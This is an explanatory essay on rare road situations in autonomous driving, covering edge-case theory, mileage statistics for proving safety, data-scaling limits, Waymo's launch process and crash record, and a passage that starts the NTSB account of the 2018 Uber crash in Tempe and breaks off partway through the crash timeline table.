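# The long tail of rare road situations in autonomous driving, and what it implies for calling robustness safety or capability work

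## Rare road situations and why more miles do not exhaust them

Autonomous driving hands some or all of a driver's work to sensors and software. Engineers automated ordinary driving early. In 1995, Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab project drove a car 2,800 miles to San Diego with nobody's hands on the steering wheel for 98% of the way. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told the US Congress that the industry had since spent perhaps $100 billion on the remaining 2% and still had a long way to go. The hardest part of that remainder is the long tail, the very large set of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

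Philip Koopman, an engineer who worked on NavLab and has studied the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives two examples in a 2026 essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. In the first, a pedestrian stands at a corner with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. An approaching car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then go. In the second, a road worker holds a pole with a stop sign on top. The car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to the side marked "slow".

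Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, and any reasonable training set includes many examples of all three. The right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Other clues may help, such as a high-visibility vest or a construction zone, but the zone may be out of sight round a bend and the pedestrian may be wearing a yellow jacket.

### Where edge cases come from

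An edge case is a situation that is missing from or under-represented in the data engineers used to train and test a driving system. How rare the situation is in the world does not determine whether it is an edge case. Workers in high-visibility vests are a common sight, but they are an edge case for a car whose developers avoided construction zones while collecting data.

Koopman used to put more weight on rarity. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) described an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. An advantage of the newer, data-based definition is that a company cannot dismiss an incident by calling it unusual. But Koopman stretches it rather far by holding that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. A car can presumably also fail at something that was common in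 its training data, and Koopman grants in the same essay that retraining on a known problem sometimes does not work.

The most obvious source of edge cases is a new object. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) describes a test car that encountered kangaroos in Australia. Its software estimated the distance to an animal by assuming that the animal's feet were on the ground, so the estimate was wrong when a kangaroo was in mid-hop. Koopman's own team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

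New combinations of familiar things are harder to list. The two stop signs are one example, and a student wearing a T-shirt printed with a large stop sign is another. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give about a million combinations, and a street scene has far more than twenty features. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, makes the same point geometrically, since the number of corners in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. Most of these combinations are harmless. Koopman, Kane and Black reserve the term "corner case" for an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. They count it as an edge case only if the combination affects the system in a way that the individual conditions did not.

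Finally, some events are a regular part of driving but too rare to turn up in the data. Koopman compares them to lottery prizes. The odds of winning the Powerball jackpot are one in 292 million, so someone who studied a million tickets to learn what Powerball pays out would probably not see the prize that people buy tickets for. Driving data can miss severe crashes in the same way, though a crash brings a large loss instead of a large prize.

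More driving helps with all of these, to different degrees. A few weeks of driving in Australia will supply encounters with kangaroos, but no feasible amount of driving will supply every combination of circumstances. Simulation fills the gap only for situations that somebody has thought to simulate, so a billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have revealed the problem with them.

### Driver assistance, driverless operation and nines

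How much the tail matters depends on who is responsible for it. Driver assistance is automation that steers and brakes while a human driver must watch and take over; on the scale of the engineering body SAE it is Level 2. Driverless operation, Level 4, means driving with no human responsible in the car, within set limits. A taxi run this way is a robotaxi. The limits in question, the operating limits, are the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which a system may drive. (The trade calls them the operational design domain.)

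Engineers often express reliability in nines. A system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. Koopman points out that a feature that corrects a driver's mistake nine times out of ten is a gain, as long as it causes no crash the tenth time. A driverless car must handle everything itself, with no driver to correct its mistakes, so 90% is nowhere near enough. US drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the share of miles driven without a death was just short of eight nines. NavLab's 98% was less than two nines, and it measured something much easier.

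Safety work lowers the chance or severity of harm from a system, while capability work widens what the system can do or where a company can use and sell it. Long-tail robustness, a system's ability to behave acceptably in rare situations, including ones it has never met, could count as either. A company can sell driver assistance that leaves rare situations to the driver, but it cannot run a robotaxi that way. A robotaxi that mishandles flooded roads endangers its passengers and cannot take fares in a flood, so one repair would fix both problems. People who work on AI safety in general like to cite driving as an example, and whether it is a good one depends heavily on how such repairs turn out in practice.

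### Fixing cases one at a time

Suppose a car faces 100 types of hazard, each of which occurs once per million miles. Together they produce one event every 10,000 miles. If there were instead 100,000 types, each occurring once per billion miles, the total rate would be the same, so an engineer could not tell the two cases apart by counting the incidents in the log.

The engineers now fix 90 types of rare situation in each world. In the first world, ten types remain and an event occurs every 100,000 miles, a tenfold improvement. In the second, 99,910 types remain and an event occurs every 10,009 miles, an improvement of about 0.1%.

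The idea comes from a 2018 paper by Koopman. Its abstract, posted as *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, warns that if surprises have a heavy tail (another term for a long tail), a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing could never reach acceptable safety. Koopman's slides from that October, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, give the example of a car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each kind shows up about ten times and, with luck, the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, only 1% show up, and fixing all of those reduces the rate only to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

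The contrast holds even if the engineers are extremely good. Let them fix every type permanently the first time a car meets it. The two worlds from the start then develop like this:

| Miles driven | Miles between events, 100 types | Miles between events, 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | about 27,000 | 10,010 |
| 10 million | practically no hazards left | 10,100 |
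| 100 million | practically no hazards left | about 11,050 |
| 1 billion | practically no hazards left | about 27,000 |

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the formula behind the table, which assumes that all situations are equally common. After D encounters with K types of situation, the share not yet mastered is e^(−D/K), so with a thousand times as many types, reaching the same share takes a thousand times as many encounters.

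Some real hazards are more common than others, which explains why progress can look so good at first. Koopman describes this with a 90/10 rule, in which about 90% of the trouble comes from the most common 10% of edge cases. Fixing those cases cuts failures tenfold. Another tenfold cut requires work on the other 90% of cases, which together supply only a tenth of the incidents to learn from.

Koopman, Kane and Black would consider the table far too optimistic about engineers' repairs, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Hazards also don't arrive independently. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so if unfamiliar costumes confuse one car on Halloween, they may confuse many that night, before anyone can write a fix. Testing has a related weakness, called the "pesticide paradox". Debugging a system until it passes a set of tests removes the faults those tests can reveal, but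 may leave others that differ only subtly.

American companies do some of this fixing in public through software recalls, which are formal US safety-defect filings whose remedy is a software change or a limit on use. A recall that works removes one type of hazard, or a family of them. How much this matters depends on how many types remain, which no one can tell from the filing.

The weak point in this arithmetic is its assumption that fixing one type does nothing for the others. Teaching a car to slow down for any large object it cannot identify would fix thousands of types at once, including kangaroos. Tech Brew (2026) reported a similar view from within the industry, that rote memorisation needs hundreds of millions of miles, whereas a system that understands something about how people behave, and can reason from it, needs far less data. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues the opposite,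 that rare problems differ in kind and patching one will not fix the next. Neither source settles the question, because the answer depends on the particular system and the particular repair. Koopman's slide on the real world has the suitably careful heading "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

Koopman's 2018 abstract recommends that cars be able to detect a surprise and stay safe even if they cannot identify it. Companies currently achieve this partly through remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere respond to a car's queries or propose a path when its software is uncertain. This depends on the car requesting help, and Koopman writes that machine learning tends to be over-confident in just these cases.

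### How many miles would prove a car safe

Another approach is to count the deaths that hazards cause rather than the hazards themselves. If the cars drive far enough, their death rate should show whether the engineers have fixed enough hazards. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the policy research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive.

They took as their benchmark the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Write F for the chance of a death in any one mile, so that F is 1.09 in 100 million for a car exactly as safe as the benchmark. The chance that such a car drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than this, n has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%. A car at or above the benchmark rate would then have been unlikely to get so far with a clean record. Setting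 (1 − F)^n equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

For a very small F, the denominator is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3 divided by F, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless cars had driven roughly that far by the middle of 2026.

The 275-million-mile figure assumes that nobody dies. By construction, a car exactly as safe as the benchmark has only a one in twenty chance of driving that far without a death, and a car twice as safe has a bit better than a one in five chance. Most fleets would therefore have at least one death and need to drive further. Using a slightly higher human death rate, from 2016, Koopman, Kane and Black calculated that a car would need 255 million miles with no deaths, 403 million with one, and 535 million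 with two.

Stronger claims require much more driving. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles. More common events require much less driving. The equivalent of the 275 million figure is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, so a company can draw solid conclusions about its crashes long before it can draw any about deaths.

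The calculation would be the same if every death had one cause, but the long tail makes it harder to satisfy the conditions under which the miles count. The miles have to be representative of where the car will drive, and the car has to stay the same. A company that fixes edge cases as it meets them changes the software all the time, and Koopman, Kane and Black argue that it generally should not take credit for miles driven before the last change that could affect safety. Applied strictly, this rule resets the count to zero after every fix.

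In a mailing list message (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), Koopman (2025) called the RAND paper dated and listed problems that later work had found with such calculations. Changes to the roads and software updates, which may be weekly, can invalidate earlier experience. The human death rate varies a lot with circumstances, which gives companies an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. An average can also hide risk that has shifted from one group of people to another. Most of these problems are reasons to trust a given number of miles less, so they do little to support the idea of proving safety by driving.

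Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* that nobody has to prove a car better than human drivers before releasing it. It is enough to decide that the car is unlikely to be much worse. Society treats teenage drivers this way, giving them a licence after a very basic test and taking it away if they drive badly. A company could likewise test a car on tracks and in simulation, then on public roads with safety drivers, before releasing it on trial. If incidents mounted up, the company could narrow the car's operating limits or withdraw it.

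Templeton's approach seems right for launching a robotaxi, and Kalra and Paddock are closer to it than their title suggests, since they too recommend pilot studies and rules that adapt to what the pilots find. At the human rate, a reported crash occurs about every half a million miles, so a trial would expose a very bad driver fairly quickly. It would take much longer to expose a car that drives well but can fail fatally in a situation it meets once in a hundred million miles. The approach gives the car the benefit of the doubt, and other road users carry the risk in the meantime.

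### How fast a system can learn the tail

Miles driven provide training data as well as evidence. With enough of them, a learning system might learn to handle rare situations without anyone having to find and fix each one by hand. People hope for this especially from end-to-end models, in which a single learned network turns sensor data into driving decisions without separately engineered stages.

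Rarity alone slows such learning. If the frequencies of situations follow a Zipf distribution, as word frequencies roughly do, the i-th most common situation occurs in proportion to 1/i^β, where β is above 1 and values closer to 1 mean a heavier tail. A situation with frequency p will probably not appear until the system has seen about 1/p examples, so after T examples the situations still missing are roughly those with frequencies below 1/T. The sum of their frequencies is the unlearned share of driving, which falls as T to the power −(β−1)/β. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derived this exponent for Zipf-distributed data. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, research on debugging, assembly and repair work had independently produced the same formula.

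Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published a more pessimistic result in May 2026. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) adds a second difficulty, that driving often has several right answers. A driver might reasonably pass an obstacle on either side, but a recording shows only the side the driver chose.

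Their model is a small network with one hidden layer. Nine-tenths of its training examples are variations on a single common scene with two equally correct answers, and each example gives one of the two at random. The other tenth are rare examples, each with one correct answer, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, in which each example slightly adjusts the network's weights.

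Each time a particular rare example appears, it moves the relevant weight in the right direction. If the example appears with probability p at each step, these moves add up to something proportional to p × T after T steps. The common scene moves the same weight at random. Those moves cancel on average, but they still leave the weight at a distance from where it started that is proportional to the square root of T/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The network can learn the rare example only once that example's total effect exceeds this random drift, which takes at least about 1/(d × p²) steps. An example that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much training, even though ten times as much would show it to the network equally often.

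With the noise, the exponent for the whole tail is (β−1)/(2β), half its value without noise. When β = 1.25, the exponent is 0.1, so error falls as data to the power −0.1. Halving the error then takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much data, and cutting it a hundredfold takes 10^20 times as much. The companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), gives a figure of 10^40 for a ten-thousandfold cut.

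The "error" in the derivation is the share of situations, weighted by frequency, that the network has not yet learned. The exponent relates this share to the number of training steps, which is also the amount of data if every step uses a new example. This error is not a crash rate, because many unlearned situations will be harmless and a few will be deadly, and the exponent does not distinguish between them.

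The thousandfold figure is also very sensitive to β. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe β = 2 as a moderate tail. The exponent is then 0.25, and halving the error takes 16 times the data, which a large company might well manage. They give no measurement of β for driving. The value 1.25 reproduces an exponent of about 0.1, which they take from research on language models. Without the assumed noise from ambiguous answers, halving the error at β = 1.25 would take 32 times the data instead of about a thousand.

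Like the arithmetic of fixing cases, the argument also assumes that learning one rare example does not help the network with the others, because the correct answers can be as arbitrary as coin tosses. Actual road hazards surely have more in common than that. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, but have not proved, that larger networks would do even worse than their small one because noise would build up from layer to layer. But larger networks may also be better at using what the hazards have in common.

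Mobileye produced this analysis and had a commercial interest in it. Its *Diagnosing the Long Tail* presented the two posts as the scientific background to Meteor and Genario, tools the company was unveiling for finding rare scenarios and training on them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have also held this position for a decade. Their 2016 paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, described cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than a system built from meaningful parts. The mathematics is short enough to check and looks sound within its assumptions, but it is doubtful whether the result for the small network applies to real roads.

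Measurements on driving data show diminishing returns, though they cannot confirm the 0.1. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites two earlier studies as finding power-law improvements with more data. A third study, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann et al., 2025), found roughly log-linear gains, meaning that each doubling of the data yields about the same improvement. Such studies mostly measure average performance, which rare situations barely affect. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road facing traffic. A system could fail in that situation every time and its average error would hardly change.

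Their advice to concentrate training on rare cases, instead of collecting more of everything, has some independent support. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare scenarios to the training data helped more than adding scenarios at random.

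## Google and Waymo: from demonstration drives to 270 million driverless miles

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. The company's founders asked the team to complete ten routes on California roads, each about 100 miles long, without a human touching the controls. The team had completed all ten by the autumn of 2010. It took another ten years before the public in Phoenix could hail one of the cars with no one in the driver's seat.

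A demonstration drive has to work only once, and the team can try again tomorrow if a double-parked truck spoils it, but a taxi has to handle whatever is on the street that day with a passenger on board. Chris Urmson, who then led the project, wrote in 2014 that a mile of city driving was much more complex than a mile of freeway. By then the cars could handle thousands of city situations that they couldn't have handled two years earlier. In a 2015 talk, Urmson showed a car slowing down and coping with a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck in circles on the road, a situation no planner would have thought to list.

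In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel, no pedals and nobody else inside. This was the first such ride by a member of the public on public roads, but it was a demonstration. Google turned the project into a separate company, Waymo, at the end of 2016. A year later Waymo removed the test drivers from some of its cars in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. It launched a commercial service in December 2018, but usually kept an employee behind the wheel. It opened the driverless version to the public only in October 2020.

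Waymo described those years mostly in numbers. In an application for a driverless permit, it cited nearly a decade of work, 5 million miles on public roads, more than a billion simulated miles a year and thousands of tests. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) then described 6.1 million miles with trained operators ready to take over. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done if left alone, and counted any simulated collision alongside the real ones. Waymo considered the 6.1 million miles enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor crashes.

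These totals don't measure how much of the work went on rare situations. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives examples of what remained to be solved, drawn from the one-way streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The streets are so narrow that one stopped vehicle blocks the road, and the right response depends on why it has stopped. If the driver is texting, a gentle honk is appropriate. A garbage truck will stop again every few yards, so it is best to take the next side street, whereas a delivery truck is worth waiting for. If someone is helping a frail person out of a car, even a gentle honk is rude. One morning, roadworks closed the only legal way out of Brooks's street, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street.

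Brooks expected problems like these to delay driverless cars for a very long time. Waymo was running some in Chandler within months of the essay, but Chandler has wide streets and little rain. Choosing an easy place let the company start before it had solved the problems of driving in Cambridge.

### Other companies' launch dates

Several companies missed dates they had announced. Nissan said in 2013 that it would sell self-driving cars by 2020. Ford promised in 2016 that a car with no steering wheel or pedals would be working for a ride-hailing service by 2021. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxis in dense cities in 2019, but its subsidiary Cruise gave up that date in July 2019.

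Ford was developing autonomous vehicles through Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company it owned jointly with Volkswagen. Argo's cars could handle ordinary driving, and by May 2022 a few were running without drivers in Miami and Austin. Argo closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford moved its spending to driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner.

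Farley's reason was commercial, and Ford might have continued if investors had been more patient. But the long tail was a large part of why they faced such a long wait, because a company developing robotaxis has to pay for years of work on rare situations before it can collect many fares.

### How Waymo decides that a version may launch

Waymo has published the method it uses to approve a new version, though not the pass marks. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same analysis before any major step, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new area or a new type of vehicle. Some of the criteria cover cybersecurity or the tracking of known bugs. Others concern how the car is likely to drive, and four of these matter most for the long tail.

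Waymo's engineers test collision avoidance by putting the candidate software through simulated conflicts that another road user starts, for instance by running a red light. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the steps before a launch in a new area. Engineers assemble a set of scenarios for that area, run the software through each one, and record whether the car collides and whether a serious injury would be likely. They then combine the results. They also compare the set with those for earlier areas to see what is new.

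Waymo compares these results with a model of a sober, attentive driver who is already looking at the danger when it appears. It calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This is a more demanding standard than the average driver, since nobody is attentive all the time. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company had already rejected a comparison with drivers at their worst as too easy. The software gains credit in scenarios where it does better than the model and loses credit where it does worse. The minimum score applies to each group of scenarios as a whole, so a car can apparently fail a particular scenario and still pass.

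Another criterion is the predicted collision rate at each level of severity. Waymo estimates it from real and simulated collisions, compares it with a human benchmark, and checks whether the new version is worse than the last.

A third criterion addresses the long tail more directly. Waymo keeps a catalogue of foreseeable scenarios that could cause severe injury, tests the car on them, and monitors how often it discovers new ones. If Waymo published this discovery rate, outsiders could reasonably guess whether the car faces closer to 100 types of hazard or 100,000. With 100, its incidents would soon start to repeat, while with 100,000, almost every one would be new.

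The fourth criterion, "impeded progress", covers cars that stop where they should not, get stranded or slow down without good reason. A stranded robotaxi is a hazard and also loses Waymo the fare. Waymo sets target rates for such events near high-speed roads, for delays to other vehicles, and for trips that end with staff collecting the car.

The specialists responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. The board decides whether to approve a version and can set conditions, such as excluding dense fog from its operating limits, releasing it to part of the fleet first, capping the total mileage, or allowing fewer miles in a city where the rain is less predictable. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a whole deployment in the past.

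This seems a sensible way to make a decision that can't be based on a single number, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Everyone in the chain of approval works for Waymo, the company combines the twelve results by judgement, and the paper gives one threshold only as "X%".

The staged widening is easier for outsiders to see. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. It rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco, and from 140,000 in 2023 to about 5 million in 2024 in Los Angeles. In California, Waymo also needs official permission to widen its limits, and it received one such approval on 21 November 2025, according to a company filing.

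Waymo's ridership also grew, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By mid-November 2026, Fortune reported more than half a million a week, on city streets alone. Waymo's published crash analysis covers five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

### The crash record

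The early evidence was limited. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) examined the first million miles with no human at the wheel and found no reported injuries and two collisions comparable to those in a federal sample of more serious crashes. At 7.1 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark of 2.78, but that rate was based on only three crashes. A peer-reviewed successor, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles, enough to compare eleven types of crash separately.

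The latest analysis on Waymo's safety site covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It counts every qualifying crash, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or the benchmark car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
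| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo calculates that, over the whole distance, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had. It also calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three instead of 58. Waymo counts a crash as this severe only if a police report confirms it, and lists the severity as unknown if it has not obtained the report in time, so the true number of these crashes for its cars could be a little higher.

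The improvement varies widely by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, and seven involving pedestrians instead of 93. But they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

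In most of these crashes, another road user probably ran into the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from all operators of driverless cars and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as it was hit. Among human drivers the two are equally common, because each rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car. Automated cars could produce the same pattern by braking abruptly and causing others to hit them. Jang found no sign of this, but the test was indirect.

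### How to build a human baseline

The percentages depend heavily on the human figures. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. This is correct because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and the human mileage total includes the miles driven by all of them, while Waymo's total includes only its own vehicles' miles.

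Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to Waymo. It then divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the number of miles its own cars drive there. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so the benchmark is higher when the cars drive mostly downtown.

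*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), built its baseline differently. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial bumps to the federal government, so the three researchers read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three had to agree on each case. They counted "maybe" as yes, which works against Waymo, and did not correct the police data on human drivers.

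On this basis Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. But some of the detailed results are based on very few crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes, and its crash rate in Austin was 3% higher, based on two.

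In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%. Much of the difference from Waymo's results comes from the baselines used for human drivers. The IIHS baseline there is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. Correcting the IIHS figures for unreported crashes makes them match Waymo's almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but raises the San Francisco figure to only 1.87. Geography presumably explains most of the remaining gap between the baselines, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use most.

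San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts, so replacing 6.71 with 1.87 lowers the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes lowers it to 57%. Both changes are probably unfair to Waymo, which drives in harder places than the average Bay Area motorist and has to report every injury. Only a much larger error in the baseline would eliminate the advantage.

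### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Driving 275 million miles without a death would show that a car is no worse than human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly that far, but people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after a second vehicle hit him. The Waymo does not seem to have caused either crash, but both deaths still count because the comparison ignores fault for human drivers too.

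Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles used earlier partly because a fatal crash often involves several vehicles.) At that rate, a rough estimate for 271 million miles is six fatal crashes. Waymo has had about three serious or fatal crashes in total, so at most three confirmed fatal ones. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, and two or fewer about 6% of the time. The record therefore suggests fewer deaths than with human drivers, but the difference does not meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

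Waymo also cites a simulation in which it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is less impressive given that software that is never drunk and keeps to the speed limit would not start many of those conflicts. Reconstructions of human crashes also can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

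The same gap affects a broader argument on Waymo's site, that cars unable to handle most of the challenges humans face could not have such low crash rates. This is right about challenges that a large fleet meets every week, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but it gives little evidence about how the cars would handle a situation that arises once in 100 million miles. The mileage total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that splitting the total by version would leave too little data, which is true, but the current version's own record is necessarily much shorter.

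### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that they keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's main answer is the local weighting, which removes much of the problem but cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. The cities in the analysis also get no appreciable snow. The comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so the 82% does not apply to them. IIHS president David Harkey seems about right in saying that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

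Critics also point out that Waymo analyses its own safety. The company publishes its data, uses methods from peer-reviewed papers and invites others to repeat the calculations. Researchers in the IIHS study judged each crash themselves, but they too relied on Waymo for the mileage and on operators for the descriptions. Jang's study gives a reason to be cautious about such descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed the automated car striking the other vehicle, but a language model that read the descriptions identified it as the striking car in only seven, apparently because the model followed the operator's framing. The IIHS researchers may be harder to sway, but they were reading the same kind of text.

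Another complaint is that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues stress that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It uses the attentive-driver model in its simulations instead. It also cites research with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent car models, whose owners already make fewer claims than average.

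Waymo's cars could also be compared with professional drivers, but Waymo says no public data allow this across a wide range of crash outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted a simpler comparison in San Francisco, using all crashes. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often, so Waymo's favourable record cannot be generalised to all driverless cars.

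Empty cars make the injury figures look better, because a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS crash sample were empty. Jang found that empty cars explained about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injured someone. Waymo makes the good point in reply that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by 82% as well.

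Waymo has a weaker answer on harms other than crashes. In March 2026, one of its driverless cars blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. There was no collision, so the incident does not appear in the crash comparison, even though the delay may have mattered to a patient. Waymo correctly points out that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but that does not cover incidents like this one. The company sets target rates for improper stops and delays to other vehicles before each release, so it presumably already has relevant figures, which it should publish alongside its crash data.

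## Uber's fatal test crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software. One employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Uber was well behind Waymo, which was already running some cars without test drivers in nearby Chandler.

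The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash almost to the tenth of a second.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, on a dry road with working street lights. Herzberg was crossing from left to right, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Radar detected her first, from about 350 feet away. After that, the system's labels for her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

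| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
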